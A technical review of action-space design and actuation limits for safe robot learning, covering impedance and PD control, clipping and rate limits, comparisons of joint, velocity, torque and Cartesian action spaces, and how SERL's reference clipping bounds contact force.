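# Action-space design and actuation limits for safe robot learning

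## What lies between a learned policy and a robot's motors?

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data or from its own trial and error instead of replaying motions that an engineer programmed. The result is a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to an action, typically 10 to 50 times a second. Today this function is usually a neural network. The policy almost never drives the motors directly. Engineers put a conventional controller in between and decide what an action means to that controller, such as a target position for the hand or a speed for a joint. The policy's action space is the set of commands it can issue, together with the meaning the controller gives them. Actuation limits are the caps that engineers put on those commands and on the resulting motion and force.

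These choices matter most in reinforcement learning, where the policy learns by trial and error. The robot tries an action, a reward signal scores the result, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. At the start there are no scores to learn from, so many actions are random. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* that this near-random phase lasts a long time and can be dangerous and expensive on a real robot.

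Many teams train first in simulation, which removes the danger. But simulators still reproduce some things badly, such as friction, small clearances and soft materials (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*). These are what matter when a robot plugs in a connector, so teams still train on real arms. In *VLA-Precision*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on physical arms to improve a large pretrained policy in nine chemistry-laboratory tasks, including sliding glass cuvettes into a rack with a tolerance of ±0.3 mm. After an average of 46 minutes of this training per task, the arms succeeded in 98.3% of trials.

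### One command on its way down

*SERL* (Luo, Hu et al., 2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on real arms, uses a control stack that is still typical. The policy issues a setpoint, here a target pose for the hand, ten times a second. A controller running at 1,000 Hz tracks it, so each setpoint covers 100 controller ticks. If the hand is inserting a connector and meets the circuit board on the fifth tick, the policy issues no new setpoint for the remaining 95, and the controller has to keep the connector's pins from bending.

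The number of control ticks per policy decision varies from robot to robot. In *JAEGER* (2025), a control system for humanoids, a 50 Hz policy sits above a 500 Hz interface, so each decision lasts 10 ticks. Aljalbout and colleagues ran their policies at 60 Hz above a 1,000 Hz loop, or about 17 ticks per decision. A decision from a large pretrained policy can last longer. The one Su and colleagues trained outputs a chunk of several consecutive actions at once, and the arm executes it before the next decision.

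The middle layer is useful partly because a policy running at 1,000 Hz would have very little time to compute each command. The Franka arm, a seven-jointed research robot common in this literature, needs a new command every millisecond. According to the manual for *libfranka*, Franka Robotics' programming library for the arm, an outside program has roughly 300 microseconds of each millisecond for its own computation. Few networks that process camera images could keep up. When a command fails to arrive, the arm extrapolates from earlier ones, and after 20 misses in a row it ends the control loop.

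The controller outputs a torque for each joint, but there are more layers below it. The Franka arm adds the torque needed to cancel gravity and motor friction, then sends the sum to the joints. Motor drives then convert the torque command into electric current. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Action Space Design*, a 2025 guide for practitioners, electric actuators typically do this in a separate high-frequency loop. Shadow Robot's *Control Description* for its robot hand lists a 1,000 Hz loop on the host computer and, below it, a 5,000 Hz loop at the motor, where a separate torque limit applies.

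### The spring and the damper

The controller in the SERL stack is an impedance controller: it makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper joined it to the setpoint. In its basic form the law is

F = K (x_d − x) + D (v_d − v)

Here F is the force that the controller produces at the hand, x is the hand's measured pose, x_d is the setpoint, v is the measured velocity and v_d is the target velocity. K is the stiffness, the restoring force per unit of displacement, and D is the damping, the resisting force per unit of velocity. For rotations, torque replaces force and angle replaces displacement. The controller then computes the joint torques τ = JᵀF, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian J, the matrix that relates joint velocities to hand velocity. Luo and colleagues also include a feed-forward force and a correction for Coriolis forces, which arise when several joints rotate at once.

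Example code in the Franka Robotics manual sets the stiffness K to 2,000 newtons per metre along each axis. At that stiffness, a setpoint 1 cm below a hard tabletop makes the hand press down with 20 N, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, for as long as the setpoint stays there. The formula has no upper limit on F, which grows with the distance between hand and setpoint. This is why much of the safety engineering in this field involves limiting where the setpoint may go.

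Lowering K is the obvious remedy, but it can make the controller too soft. Luo and colleagues write that an overly stiff controller might bend the fragile pins of a circuit-board component, while an overly soft one might struggle to bring the part into position quickly.

Walking robots, and many arms, use the same law joint by joint. Engineers then call it a PD controller, for proportional-derivative, because one term is proportional to the error and the other to the error's rate of change:

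τ = k_p (q_d − q) + k_d (ω_d − ω)

Here τ is the joint torque, q and q_d are the measured and target angles, ω and ω_d are the measured and target velocities, and k_p and k_d are the stiffness and damping gains. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), a network sets q_d for the 12 joints used for walking 50 times a second, while ω_d stays at zero. The damping term, k_d(ω_d − ω), then reduces to −k_d ω, which only resists joint motion.

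### What an action can mean

The common action spaces differ in which of these symbols the policy sets. A torque action sets τ directly and skips the controller. This gives the policy full command of the robot, but as Aljalbout and colleagues explain, the policy must also account for the arm's geometry and dynamics, since the reward usually concerns the hand or an object, not the joints. A joint-position action sets q_d. A joint-velocity action sets ω_d, and in their implementation the software obtains q_d by adding up the commanded velocities over time. An end-effector action (the end-effector is the hand or tool) sets x_d or v_d, and the software then finds joint motions that achieve it. The Franka arm accepts all of these at 1,000 Hz, according to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Overview*.

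The choice of action space determines how work is divided between the policy and the controller. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), position control leaves the dynamics to the controller, while velocity and torque control demand more of the policy. Zhang and colleagues found that learned policies for tasks with sustained contact mostly output poses, forces or impedance settings rather than raw torques. Commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces, and a compliant controller at least makes the trade-off between position accuracy and contact force explicit.

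Position and velocity commands can also be absolute or relative. An absolute action gives the target outright, so a random policy may send the hand towards the far side of the workspace on one step and the near side on the next. A delta action specifies a change. Take an action a between −1 and 1, a step of length Δt and a constant c. The setpoint is then one of these:

x_d = x + c·a·Δt (a change from the measured pose)

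x_d = previous x_d + c·a·Δt (a change from the previous setpoint)

Either way, a single action contributes at most c·Δt. When something blocks the hand, changes from the measured pose keep the setpoint within one step of the hand, but changes from the previous setpoint can accumulate and move the setpoint beyond the obstacle.

The scale factor is also a limit, though it is rarely called one. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to pick up a block, then moved them to a real Franka arm. For joint-velocity actions, they used a scale of 1.0 in simulation and 0.20 on the arm, so the same network output commanded a fifth of the speed on the arm.

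The action scale can also be based on the motor's maximum torque. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) sets each joint's scale to a quarter of its maximum torque divided by its stiffness. Under the PD law, an action of 1 then commands a quarter of the maximum torque if the joint is at rest in its default pose. If the joint is displaced from that pose in the direction opposite to the command, the same action commands more torque.

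### Kinds of limit

Clipping replaces a value outside the allowed range with the nearest value inside it. *FreeSpeed* (2026) describes how the controller in the LIBERO simulation benchmark clips each component of the action to between −1 and 1, then maps the result to a movement of at most 5 cm along each axis or a rotation of at most 0.5 radians about it. An action at the edge of its range is saturated. Because the controller clips each axis separately, clipping can change the direction of travel as well as shorten the step. For example, a command of (2, 0.5), which points 14 degrees off the first axis, becomes (1, 0.5), which points 27 degrees off it. Some designers choose the range so that little clipping is needed. In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest position increment is the joint's top speed divided by the controller's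 gain, so no action can command a speed above the limit. Reference clipping applies the same operation inside the fast loop, to the distance between the setpoint and the measured pose.

A rate limit caps how much a command may change from one control tick to the next. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* allows joint torque on its current arm to change by at most 1,000 newton-metres per second, or 1 newton-metre per tick.

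A gentler method is to smooth commands with a low-pass filter, which blends each new command with earlier ones. This weakens quick reversals while preserving slow trends. The filter does not replace a rate limit. Franka Robotics warns that the one in its library does not prevent a command from violating the arm's limits.

A workspace box is a region that the robot's hand may not leave. For a cube-picking task, *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses a box that runs from 0.32 to 0.62 m along one axis. It bases those bounds on the positions the hand visited while a person was steering it, leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end and adding a 2 cm margin. Laboratories handle the boundary differently. Azimi and colleagues end the attempt when the hand exits the box, so the robot stops only after it has left.

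A force cap limits how hard the robot may press. An engineer can derive the cap from the spring law or set a threshold on the force that the robot measures or estimates. The Franka arm, for example, has adjustable thresholds for detecting contact and collision. In a different design, a conventional or pretrained base controller produces most of the command, and a learned residual policy adds a correction. A residual bound limits the size of that correction.

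Engineers can implement any of these limits in the policy's software, in the controller or closer to the motor, and the choice affects how much they can rely on the limit.

### Robot, objects and people

"Safe" can refer to protecting the robot, the objects it handles or the people around it. Excessive torque, speed or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) can damage the robot, so manufacturers set limits on them. Contact force can damage objects, and the force they can withstand varies enormously; Zhang and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to exceed 5 N on a cable. For people, the relevant quantities include contact pressure, speed and distance to the machine, and the standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 set out permissible values and procedures.

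A limit that suits the arm may be useless for protecting the cable it handles. The four larger joints of the current Franka arm each have a torque limit of 87 newton-metres. With the hand half a metre from the joint's axis, that torque can produce a force of about 170 N at the hand. This is within the arm's specification but more than thirty times the force allowed on the cable.

### A limit is not a penalty

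Another way to discourage a robot from pressing too hard is to subtract points from the reward whenever it does. A penalty changes behaviour only through learning, so the robot has to press too hard, incur the penalty and update its policy, usually many times. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises most penalty methods for acting only after a violation has occurred. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) similarly objects that algorithms that learn to respect constraints may need to break them first, which rules out training them directly on a physical robot. The size of the penalty is also a problem, because one that is too small leaves the behaviour unsafe and one that is too large can slow learning, as *ROSARL* (2023) notes.

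A hard limit restricts the policy's commands before they reach the motors. It does not depend on what the policy has learned, so it holds from the first random action. For example, if the limit clips commands to 5 cm per step along an axis, a 6 cm command is reduced to 5 cm.

That guarantee covers only the quantity the limit bounds, and it is only as reliable as the code and measurements behind it. A cap on step length, for example, does not limit force. Simple clipping requires no knowledge of physics, but more sophisticated limits do. Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and it needs a model of how the robot will move to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

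Engineers can use a limit and a penalty together. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers for a small quadrotor drone with a projection filter that replaced unsafe actions. They also reduced the reward by an amount that grew with the size of each correction, to discourage the controller from proposing unsafe actions. When they added the filter only after training, the controller tracked its path poorly because it had not learned to fly with it.

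## Which action spaces work best, and which are safest?

No action space has performed best in every comparison, and the one with the highest success rate does not always produce the lowest contact forces. Researchers compare action spaces by training policies with the same learning algorithm on the same task and changing only what the policy's output represents. Nearly all report success rates, some also report how smoothly the robot moves, and very few report contact forces.

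### Springs against torques in 2019

In 2019, three research groups tested whether robots learn contact tasks better through a spring-like controller than by commanding torques directly. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared action spaces on three tasks with a simulated Franka arm: passing the hand through four points in free space, opening a door to 60 degrees, and wiping a table of unknown height. Some policies commanded joint torques, velocities or positions, and others commanded a pose for the hand. In the researchers' preferred version, the policy also chose the hand's stiffness and damping along each axis, so the hand could be stiff when moving along the table and soft when pressing into it.

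In free space, the choice of action space mattered little. Every kind of policy reached all four points except those that commanded torques and those with a very soft hand controller. The choice mattered more for opening the door. Hand-pose policies with medium, high or variable stiffness opened it almost to the target angle, though those with fixed high stiffness used larger forces. Joint-velocity policies got at most 75% of the way and often ran into joint limits, while torque and joint-position policies failed. Policies with fixed medium stiffness learned faster on this task than those with variable stiffness, because medium stiffness suited the door from the start.

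For the wiping task, Martín-Martín and colleagues reported a contact force, which is unusual. In simulation, they penalised forces above 40 N, the arm's payload. Policies that could vary the hand's stiffness pressed with 28 N on average, and the others pressed either harder or too lightly to wipe. An average is a poor guide to the brief peaks that crack things. On a real arm, they tried only the variable-stiffness policy, which wiped the board in eight of ten trials. In one of the failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered the safety stop.

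Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019), in *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, trained a simulated Kuka arm to insert a peg, hammer a nail and push a block. They trained on each task with two learning algorithms, and policies that used an impedance controller learned fastest in all six combinations. The pushing task tests gentleness indirectly, because the block stands on a narrow edge and topples if the hand hits it hard. With one algorithm, impedance policies learned this task in 0.21 million steps and torque policies in 0.59 million. With the other, impedance policies needed 0.18 million steps, and torque policies had still not learned the task after 5 million. Varin and colleagues also saw the arm move more aggressively under torque policies and collide with its surroundings in a seemingly uncontrolled way, even though they had made the tasks easier by switching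 gravity off for two and cancelling it in software for the third.

Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019), in *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, made the same kind of comparison joint by joint. Their simulated arm had to slide its hand in a circle on a table while pressing down with a constant force, and the table's height varied by up to 20 cm between attempts. In a representative run, the policy with adjustable stiffness pressed smoothly, while with fixed stiffness the force oscillated rapidly and with direct torque commands the hand kept losing contact. For a one-legged hopping robot, torque policies never learned to hop in simulation, and on the real robot the adjustable-stiffness policy jumped higher than any fixed-stiffness policy. Varying stiffness can make a robot unstable, but they saw no instability within a range they had checked beforehand.

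All three groups thus favoured a spring-like controller over raw torque, but most of their evidence came from simulation.

### What changes on a real arm

Aljalbout and colleagues showed that results in simulation can be a poor guide to results on a real robot. They trained more than 250 policies across 13 action spaces on two tasks, moving the hand to a target and pushing a wooden box across a table. They then ran the best three policies for each space on a real Franka arm and measured constraint violations, meaning the share of steps on which a policy's commands broke one of the arm's limits, such as those on joint acceleration and jerk. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

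| Action space | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real | Pushing steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 100 | 6 | 87 | 4 | 100 |
| Joint position, change from previous setpoint | 100 | 69 | 90 | 36 | 3 |
| Joint velocity | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 66 |
| Joint velocity, change from previous setpoint | 100 | 93 | 100 | 96 | 55 |
| Hand position | 99 | 25 | 100 | 57 | 92 |
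| Hand velocity | 100 | 43 | 99 | 73 | 93 |
| Joint torque | 100 | 64 | 40 | not run | 89 |

In simulation, reaching success is at or near 100% throughout, but on the real arm it ranges from 6% to 100%. Absolute joint-position policies did worst, which is partly explained by the fact that every step they commanded exceeded the arm's motion limits (last column). On the real arm, a rate limiter and a low-pass filter altered the commands for every action space except torque, so when a policy broke the limits, the arm moved differently from how it had in training.

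Action spaces that succeeded more often did not necessarily respect the limits better. Joint-position changes added to the previous setpoint broke a limit on only 3% of pushing steps but succeeded in just 36% of real trials. Joint-velocity changes, added the same way, succeeded in 96% of real trials but broke a limit on 55% of steps. Choosing by success rate alone would therefore favor a policy that depends heavily on the rate limiter beneath it.

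Aljalbout and colleagues never ran the torque policies on the real pushing task because, even with added penalties and a higher control rate, the policies were too jerky or aggressive to run close to a table without risking damage to the arm. This seems at odds with Martín-Martín and colleagues' argument for torque commands, that the commanded torque limits the force the robot can apply. The argument holds when a hand presses steadily against something, but not for an impact, because a modest torque applied for long enough can bring the hand to a high speed before contact.

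### Smooth motion, hard contact

Azimi and colleagues repeated the test with policies that use images from a camera on the arm's wrist. They compared four action spaces: increments to the hand's pose, hand-pose velocities, increments to the joint positions, and joint velocities. For each, they ran ten independent trainings in simulation on two tasks, picking up a small block and pushing it as far as possible in 12 seconds. In simulation, policies with each of the four action spaces picked up the block in 98 to 100% of attempts.

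The results below are from a real Franka arm. Picking success is the percentage of 12 trials that succeeded. The other figures are medians, and each pushing entry covers ten trials.

| Action space | Picking success | Picking jerk (m/s³) | Pushing distance (m) | Pushing jerk (m/s³) | Pushing collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose increment | 41.67% | 26.88 | 0.050 | 60.27 | 0 |
| Pose velocity | 0% | 24.55 | 0.000 | 24.85 | 2.5 |
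| Joint-position increment | 100% | 52.59 | 0.104 | 24.37 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 16.03 | 0.405 | 14.25 | 8 |

Joint velocity succeeded every time at picking, pushed the block furthest and had the lowest jerk in both tasks. It also had the most collisions in pushing, which the researchers attributed mainly to forceful contact with the block's edges. Joint-position increments picked up the block faster, in a median of 2.12 seconds against 3.58, but with more than three times the jerk.

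The collision count needs careful interpretation because joint velocity moved the block nearly four times as far as the next best action space, which gave the arm more opportunity to hit it. The count also varied widely between trials, with an interquartile range of 14.5 collisions. During training in simulation, where Azimi and colleagues counted contacts between the gripper and the floor, joint velocity ended up with the fewest. The picking figures somewhat overstate how well every action space performed, because the researchers took the two policies with the highest final reward from each set of ten, tried both on the arm and reported the better one.

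### Why velocity commands are smoother

Azimi and colleagues offer an explanation for the low jerk under velocity control. A joint's acceleration depends on the torque applied to it, so jerk reflects how much the torque changes from one step to the next. Under position control, the PD law multiplies the position error by k_p, so a sudden setpoint change of Δq_d makes the torque jump by k_p Δq_d. Velocity control uses only the damping term, k_d (ω_d − ω), so a change of Δω_d in the command makes the torque jump by k_d Δω_d. In their setup k_p was larger than k_d at every joint, so fluctuations of similar size in the policy's output caused larger torque jumps under position control.

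Velocity control also makes the joint's position smoother than the command, because integration acts as a low-pass filter. A velocity command ω_d changes the position by only ω_d Δt in a step of length Δt, so if the policy flips the command back and forth, the movements largely cancel.

The first argument depends on what counts as comparable, since k_p and k_d have different units and the action scales differ. On the real arm, a full joint-velocity action in the picking task commanded 0.2 radians per second, which moves a joint by 0.008 radians in the 40 milliseconds before the next decision. A full joint-position action moved the setpoint by 0.06 radians, over seven times as far. That scaling alone could explain some of the difference in jerk on the arm. In simulation, however, the two were close, at 0.04 and 0.05 radians per step, and joint velocity still had the lowest jerk, which supports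 the researchers' account.

Azimi and colleagues attribute the gentler contact to the joint impedance controller that carried out both kinds of increment. They had lowered its stiffness to stop the arm vibrating, so the arm gave way when it met the block. The policies had not learned to avoid hard contact. With the stiffness set higher, the same increments would presumably have made the arm press harder.

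### Why commands for the hand can fail

Cartesian actions specify how the hand should move, so the policy doesn't have to work out the arm's geometry. In Varin and colleagues' hammering task, Cartesian impedance policies located the nail much sooner than policies acting on the joints. Cartesian actions can also carry over between robots. When Martín-Martín and colleagues moved their policies from a simulated Franka arm to a simulated Sawyer arm without retraining, only those that commanded the hand still worked in free space.

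A robot arm has motors at its joints but none at its hand, so Azimi and colleagues' system converts each hand target into joint angles in software. It uses inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint positions that put the hand in a given place. If the simulator has a link length slightly wrong, the calculated joint targets are wrong on the real arm. The conversion also behaves badly near singularities, poses where the hand cannot move in some direction however the joints turn.

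A fully stretched arm is the standard example of how a small, harmless-looking hand command can become a large, abrupt joint command. If an arm with two 40 cm links pulls its hand 1 cm straight back towards the shoulder, the elbow has to bend by about 2 degrees if it starts at a right angle, but by about 18 degrees if the arm starts fully straight. Simulated motors can follow such a command, but real ones may not, because they have friction, delays and imperfect gains.

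Azimi and colleagues think this conversion explains why their Cartesian policies did much worse on the real arm. The pose-increment policy kept dragging the block towards the robot's base, even after they barred the hand from coming within 0.45 m of it. The pose-velocity policy often drifted into unstable configurations or left the workspace.

Engineers can soften the problem. To convert a desired hand acceleration into joint accelerations, Varin and colleagues invert the Jacobian J, and they do it with a small added constant α:

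J⁺ = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ + α I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. Near a singularity, J Jᵀ alone is almost impossible to invert, and the result becomes extremely large. The constant keeps the result finite but makes the robot follow the hand command less accurately. Even so, odd motions occurred near singularities early in training. The basic impedance law τ = JᵀF needs no inverse, so a Cartesian action that uses it avoids this particular failure.

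Bogdanovic and colleagues give another reason to stay in joint space. A seven-jointed arm can move its elbow while keeping its hand still. With a Cartesian action, the conversion software determines the elbow's position, so the policy can't control it. The policy might need that control, for instance to reach around an obstacle.

### Policies that copy people

Many robots now learn by imitation, copying recorded demonstrations instead of exploring at random. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared action spaces for such policies, using more than 500 trained models and over 13,000 trials on real robots. The study varied whether the policy predicts absolute targets or changes, and whether it predicts them for the joints or for the hand. In every case, a conventional position controller carried out the policy's predictions.

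Predicting changes almost always worked better. With a plain regression network, it raised the average progress score from 63.4 to 78.4 out of 100 for hand actions and from 71.2 to 79.7 for joint actions. With a generative network, which can represent several valid ways of doing a task, the score rose from 71.9 to 82.9 for hand actions and from 79.6 to 88.0 for joint actions. Joint actions usually scored higher than hand actions, but their lead shrank or disappeared when the researchers trained one policy for two different robots or adapted a large pretrained model.

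These policies predict a chunk of up to 60 actions at once, so an action expressed as a change needs a reference point. Feng and colleagues found that measuring changes from the robot's pose at the start of the chunk scored about 10% better on average than measuring them from the previous predicted action. When each change is measured from the previous prediction, every error carries over into all the later targets, and the worst-case total error grows in proportion to the length of the chunk.

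This work provides mostly indirect evidence about safety. Feng and colleagues scored progress through the task, such as whether a cup reached its place, but not how hard the gripper squeezed it.

### Legged robots favour torque more than arms do

For legged robots, the main debate is whether to use joint positions or torques as actions. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes position setpoints as the default for four-legged robots. It distinguishes this from traditional position control, in which a stiff controller follows a timed path. A learned walking policy instead uses its setpoints mostly to produce torque.

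Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, had the policy command torques instead of position setpoints, 200 times a second, on a real Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. In simulation, the torque policy learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher reward than position policies at three stiffness settings. They then kicked the standing robot downwards. It fell after the second kick with the position policy but stayed up through three with the torque policy, although its body touched the floor on the third. This is thin evidence, since people delivered the kicks and they tested each policy with only one series. They also say that training against such kicks would make the position policy more robust.

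Kim, Berseth and colleagues (2023), in *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots*, applied torque-based learning to a two-legged robot that weighs 100 kg. They suggest that torque commands might help when a foot lands earlier than expected. A position controller keeps driving the leg towards its setpoint, raising the torque as the error grows, and the impact can knock the robot off balance. A torque command does not automatically rise when the foot hits the ground. To speed up early learning, which was slow, they first trained the policy to hold the robot up against gravity.

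This contrasts with the arm, which was considered too risky to run next to a table. One difference is that feet have to strike the ground, and a leg that yields softens the impact. Control rate may also matter. Chen and colleagues argue that torque policies need to run faster than position policies, and they ran theirs at 200 Hz, while Aljalbout and colleagues ran theirs at 60 Hz. But Aljalbout and colleagues tried higher rates and saw no benefit, so rate is unlikely to be the full explanation. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a position policy with low stiffness behaved much like a torque policy, so the difference between the two types is not always large.

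### Why the rankings disagree

Action spaces that share a name can perform very differently. Sangwan and Zhang (2026), in *Same Label, Different Interface*, showed this with a simulated Franka arm that had to insert a peg, mesh gears and thread a nut. They trained two sets of policies that both commanded joint-position increments, with identical gains, filtering, control rates and torque limits. Only the action scale differed. With a scale of about 0.034 radians per decision, 26 of 30 policies succeeded in at least half of their test runs. With a scale 67 to 105 times larger, none did. The larger scale was deliberately extreme, and in a small check on the peg task, halving or doubling the original scale did no harm. Still, two studies that each tested only one of these scales could reach opposite conclusions about joint-position control.

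They then compared position and velocity control after adjusting the scales so that a given action initially added the same torque in both. Position control did clearly better on the peg and the gears, but there was no clear difference on the nut. Aljalbout and colleagues and Azimi and colleagues found the reverse on real arms. Matching the initial torque did not make the controllers equivalent, because they respond differently as the arm moves between decisions.

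Controller gains also matter. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that the best gains depend on how the policy learns, and that imitation works best with compliant, heavily damped gains. On Azimi and colleagues' arm, joint-position increments reached 100% only after careful tuning of the impedance controller, and might have ranked much lower with less tuning.

Several other differences between the studies pull the rankings apart:

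- **Contact.** In simulation, free-space tasks barely separate the action spaces, while doors and tables do. On a real arm, even free-space reaching separated them widely.
- **Hardware.** The rankings from 2019 come mostly from simulated arms, where joint velocity did not stand out. It came first in both of the studies that compared action spaces on a real Franka arm.
- **Conversion of hand commands.** Martín-Martín and colleagues turned hand errors into forces and then torques, and their Cartesian policies did well. Azimi and colleagues turned hand targets into joint angles, and theirs did badly.

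Joint velocity has the best evidence on task success for an arm that learns in simulation and then works in the real world, but that evidence comes from one model of arm and a few simple tasks with boxes and blocks. For sustained contact, a hand controller with adjustable stiffness has better support, though mostly from simulators.

### Success, smoothness and gentle contact

Action spaces are harder to rank by safety because these studies measure it in different ways. Jerk matters for the arm's own gears and motors, but an arm with low average jerk can still hit a block hard, as Azimi and colleagues' arm did under joint velocity control. Constraint violations measure how often a command exceeds the arm's limits. They don't measure whether the arm would hit a glass in its path. Collision counts cover contact with the surroundings, but they treat a light touch and a heavy blow alike unless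 the researchers set a force threshold.

Contact force is the most direct measure of safety for objects and people, but studies rarely report it. Of the seven comparisons on arms described here, only those by Martín-Martín and colleagues and by Bogdanovic and colleagues do, one as an average and the other as sample traces. Both measured it in simulation, where contact is among the hardest things to model. None of the seven compares peak forces across action spaces on a real arm or counts broken parts. An engineer who needs to know which action space is least likely to snap a connector pin would have to measure that on their own robot.

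## How does an impedance controller limit contact force?

An impedance controller pushes harder the further the setpoint is from the hand, so engineers can limit how hard the hand presses by limiting that distance, a method called reference clipping. Luo and colleagues built it into SERL's controller, and *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used it again for the contact tasks in SERL's successor, HIL-SERL. Reference clipping limits the force of sustained pressing well, but it does much less to limit the force of the initial impact, which can be many times greater.

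### A 5 N spring and a 600 N damper

On every tick of the 1,000 Hz loop, the SERL controller computes the error e, the gap between the hand and the setpoint. If the gap exceeds a chosen limit Δ, the controller acts as though the setpoint were only Δ away. Luo and colleagues give this bound for the force of the spring and damper:

|F| ≤ k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f

Here k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the loop frequency. The term k_p Δ is the spring force at maximum stretch. The other term bounds the damping force, which depends on how fast the error changes. The error always lies between −Δ and +Δ, so it can change by at most 2Δ in one tick. A tick lasts 1/f seconds, so the error changes no faster than 2Δf.

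Suppose k_p is 1,000 N/m, Δ is 5 mm, k_d is 60 N·s/m and f is 1,000 Hz. The spring term is then 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 N, but the damping term is 2 × 60 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 600 N, which is too high a limit to protect a connector pin.

For the damping term to reach 600 N, the error would have to swing from 5 mm on one side of the hand to 5 mm on the other within a millisecond. That is 10 m/s, far faster than the arm can move, so the setpoint would have to jump from one side of the hand to the other. SERL smooths the setpoint before clipping it, which should prevent such jumps. If one did occur, the damping force would last only one tick, because the error would then stay at its new limit. A force of 600 N for one millisecond changes the speed of a 5 kg mass by 0.12 m/s. The current Franka arm would not allow even that much force, because its rate limit lets a joint's torque change by only 1 newton-metre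 per tick, or about 2 N at a hand half a metre from the joint.

The 600 N figure also depends on how the software computes damping. Luo and colleagues' formula uses the rate of change of the clipped error, so the damping force is zero whenever the clip holds the error constant. Other controllers, such as the open-source one documented in learnsyslab's *Getting started controller details*, use the hand's measured velocity instead. Damping computed this way always resists the hand's motion, and jumps in the setpoint don't affect it. At 0.25 m/s, the damping force is 60 × 0.25 = 15 N. ROS Index's *SERL Franka Controllers* reproduces the description released with the SERL team's controller code. It explains the clip but gives no damping formula, so an engineer should check the source code before relying on the bound.

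The bound does not cover every force. SERL's control law adds a feed-forward force to the spring and damper, which the clip does not limit. In HIL-SERL's dynamic tasks, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the policy directly commands forces and torques at the hand, so there is no setpoint to clip and the commanded force itself has to be limited for safety. The bound is also higher for diagonal pushes if the software clips each axis separately. With a 5 mm clip on each axis, the force can reach 5 × √3 N, or about 8.7 N.

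### Why not just use a softer spring?

An engineer could also limit the force to 5 N by lowering the stiffness, but that would make the arm less accurate. If friction holds the hand back with 2 N, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m leaves the hand 2 mm short of its setpoint, which is too far for a tight connector. At 5,000 N/m it stops 0.4 mm short, and reducing Δ to 1 mm still limits the spring's force to 5 N.

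Lower stiffness alone does not cap the force either. At 200 N/m, a setpoint 10 cm inside a table still produces 20 N. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann et al., 2025) raises this objection to methods in which the policy learns to adjust its own stiffness.

### Why the clip sits in the fast loop

Luo and colleagues considered clipping the policy's action instead. In SERL, an action is a change from the hand's current pose, so limiting it to 5 mm would also hold the spring to about 5 N. But the policy outputs only ten actions a second, so the hand would need at least 6 seconds to travel 30 cm. For fragile parts such as circuit boards, Luo and colleagues say Δ is usually on the order of micrometres. With actions limited to 100 micrometres, the same trip would take five minutes, and random exploration would hardly move the hand from its starting point.

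That micrometre figure is hard to reconcile with the spring law, because at 1,000 N/m a displacement of 100 micrometres gives a force of only 0.1 N, which would barely move an arm. Luo and colleagues' reasoning also holds for larger values of Δ, though less dramatically.

With the clip in the fast loop, the policy can command a 5 cm move in a single action. As the hand moves through free space, the controller measures its pose on every tick and places the clipped setpoint 5 mm ahead of it, so the spring keeps pulling the hand forward. If the hand meets a circuit board, the clipped setpoint stops 5 mm beyond the point of contact, and the hand presses with 5 N until the next decision. Without the clip, the force could approach 50 N. The clip also limits the force when a series of delta actions has carried the raw setpoint far past the obstacle.

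Luo and colleagues state a condition under which the clip doesn't hold up free motion:

M Δ ≥ |a|_max

M is the number of control ticks per decision, and |a|_max is the largest action. With 100 ticks and a Δ of 5 mm, the left side is 50 cm, ten times the 5 cm action.

This rule of thumb is optimistic because the hand would have to catch up with the clipped setpoint on every tick, which at 5 mm per millisecond means moving at 5 m/s. But the clipped spring can push the hand with only 5 N. If the hand and the arm behind it act like a 5 kg mass, 5 N accelerates them at 1 m/s², so from rest they move at most 5 mm in the 0.1 s before the next decision.

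If the damper uses measured velocity, there is also a top speed, where damping cancels the pull of the spring:

v_max = k_p Δ / k_d = 5 / 60 ≈ 0.083 m/s

A hand at that speed takes more than three seconds to travel 30 cm, so a tight clip slows the arm in free space even when the condition holds by a wide margin. An engineer can reduce the damping to get some speed back, but the hand is then more likely to overshoot and oscillate.

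### What the SERL results show

Luo and colleagues published controller logs from two movements along the vertical axis. In the first, they commanded the hand to move into a hard surface and keep going after contact, and the clipped setpoint stayed close to the hand. In the second, they commanded a fast movement through free space, and the clip did not block it. The logged positions confirm that the clip works as designed, but they don't show the contact force.

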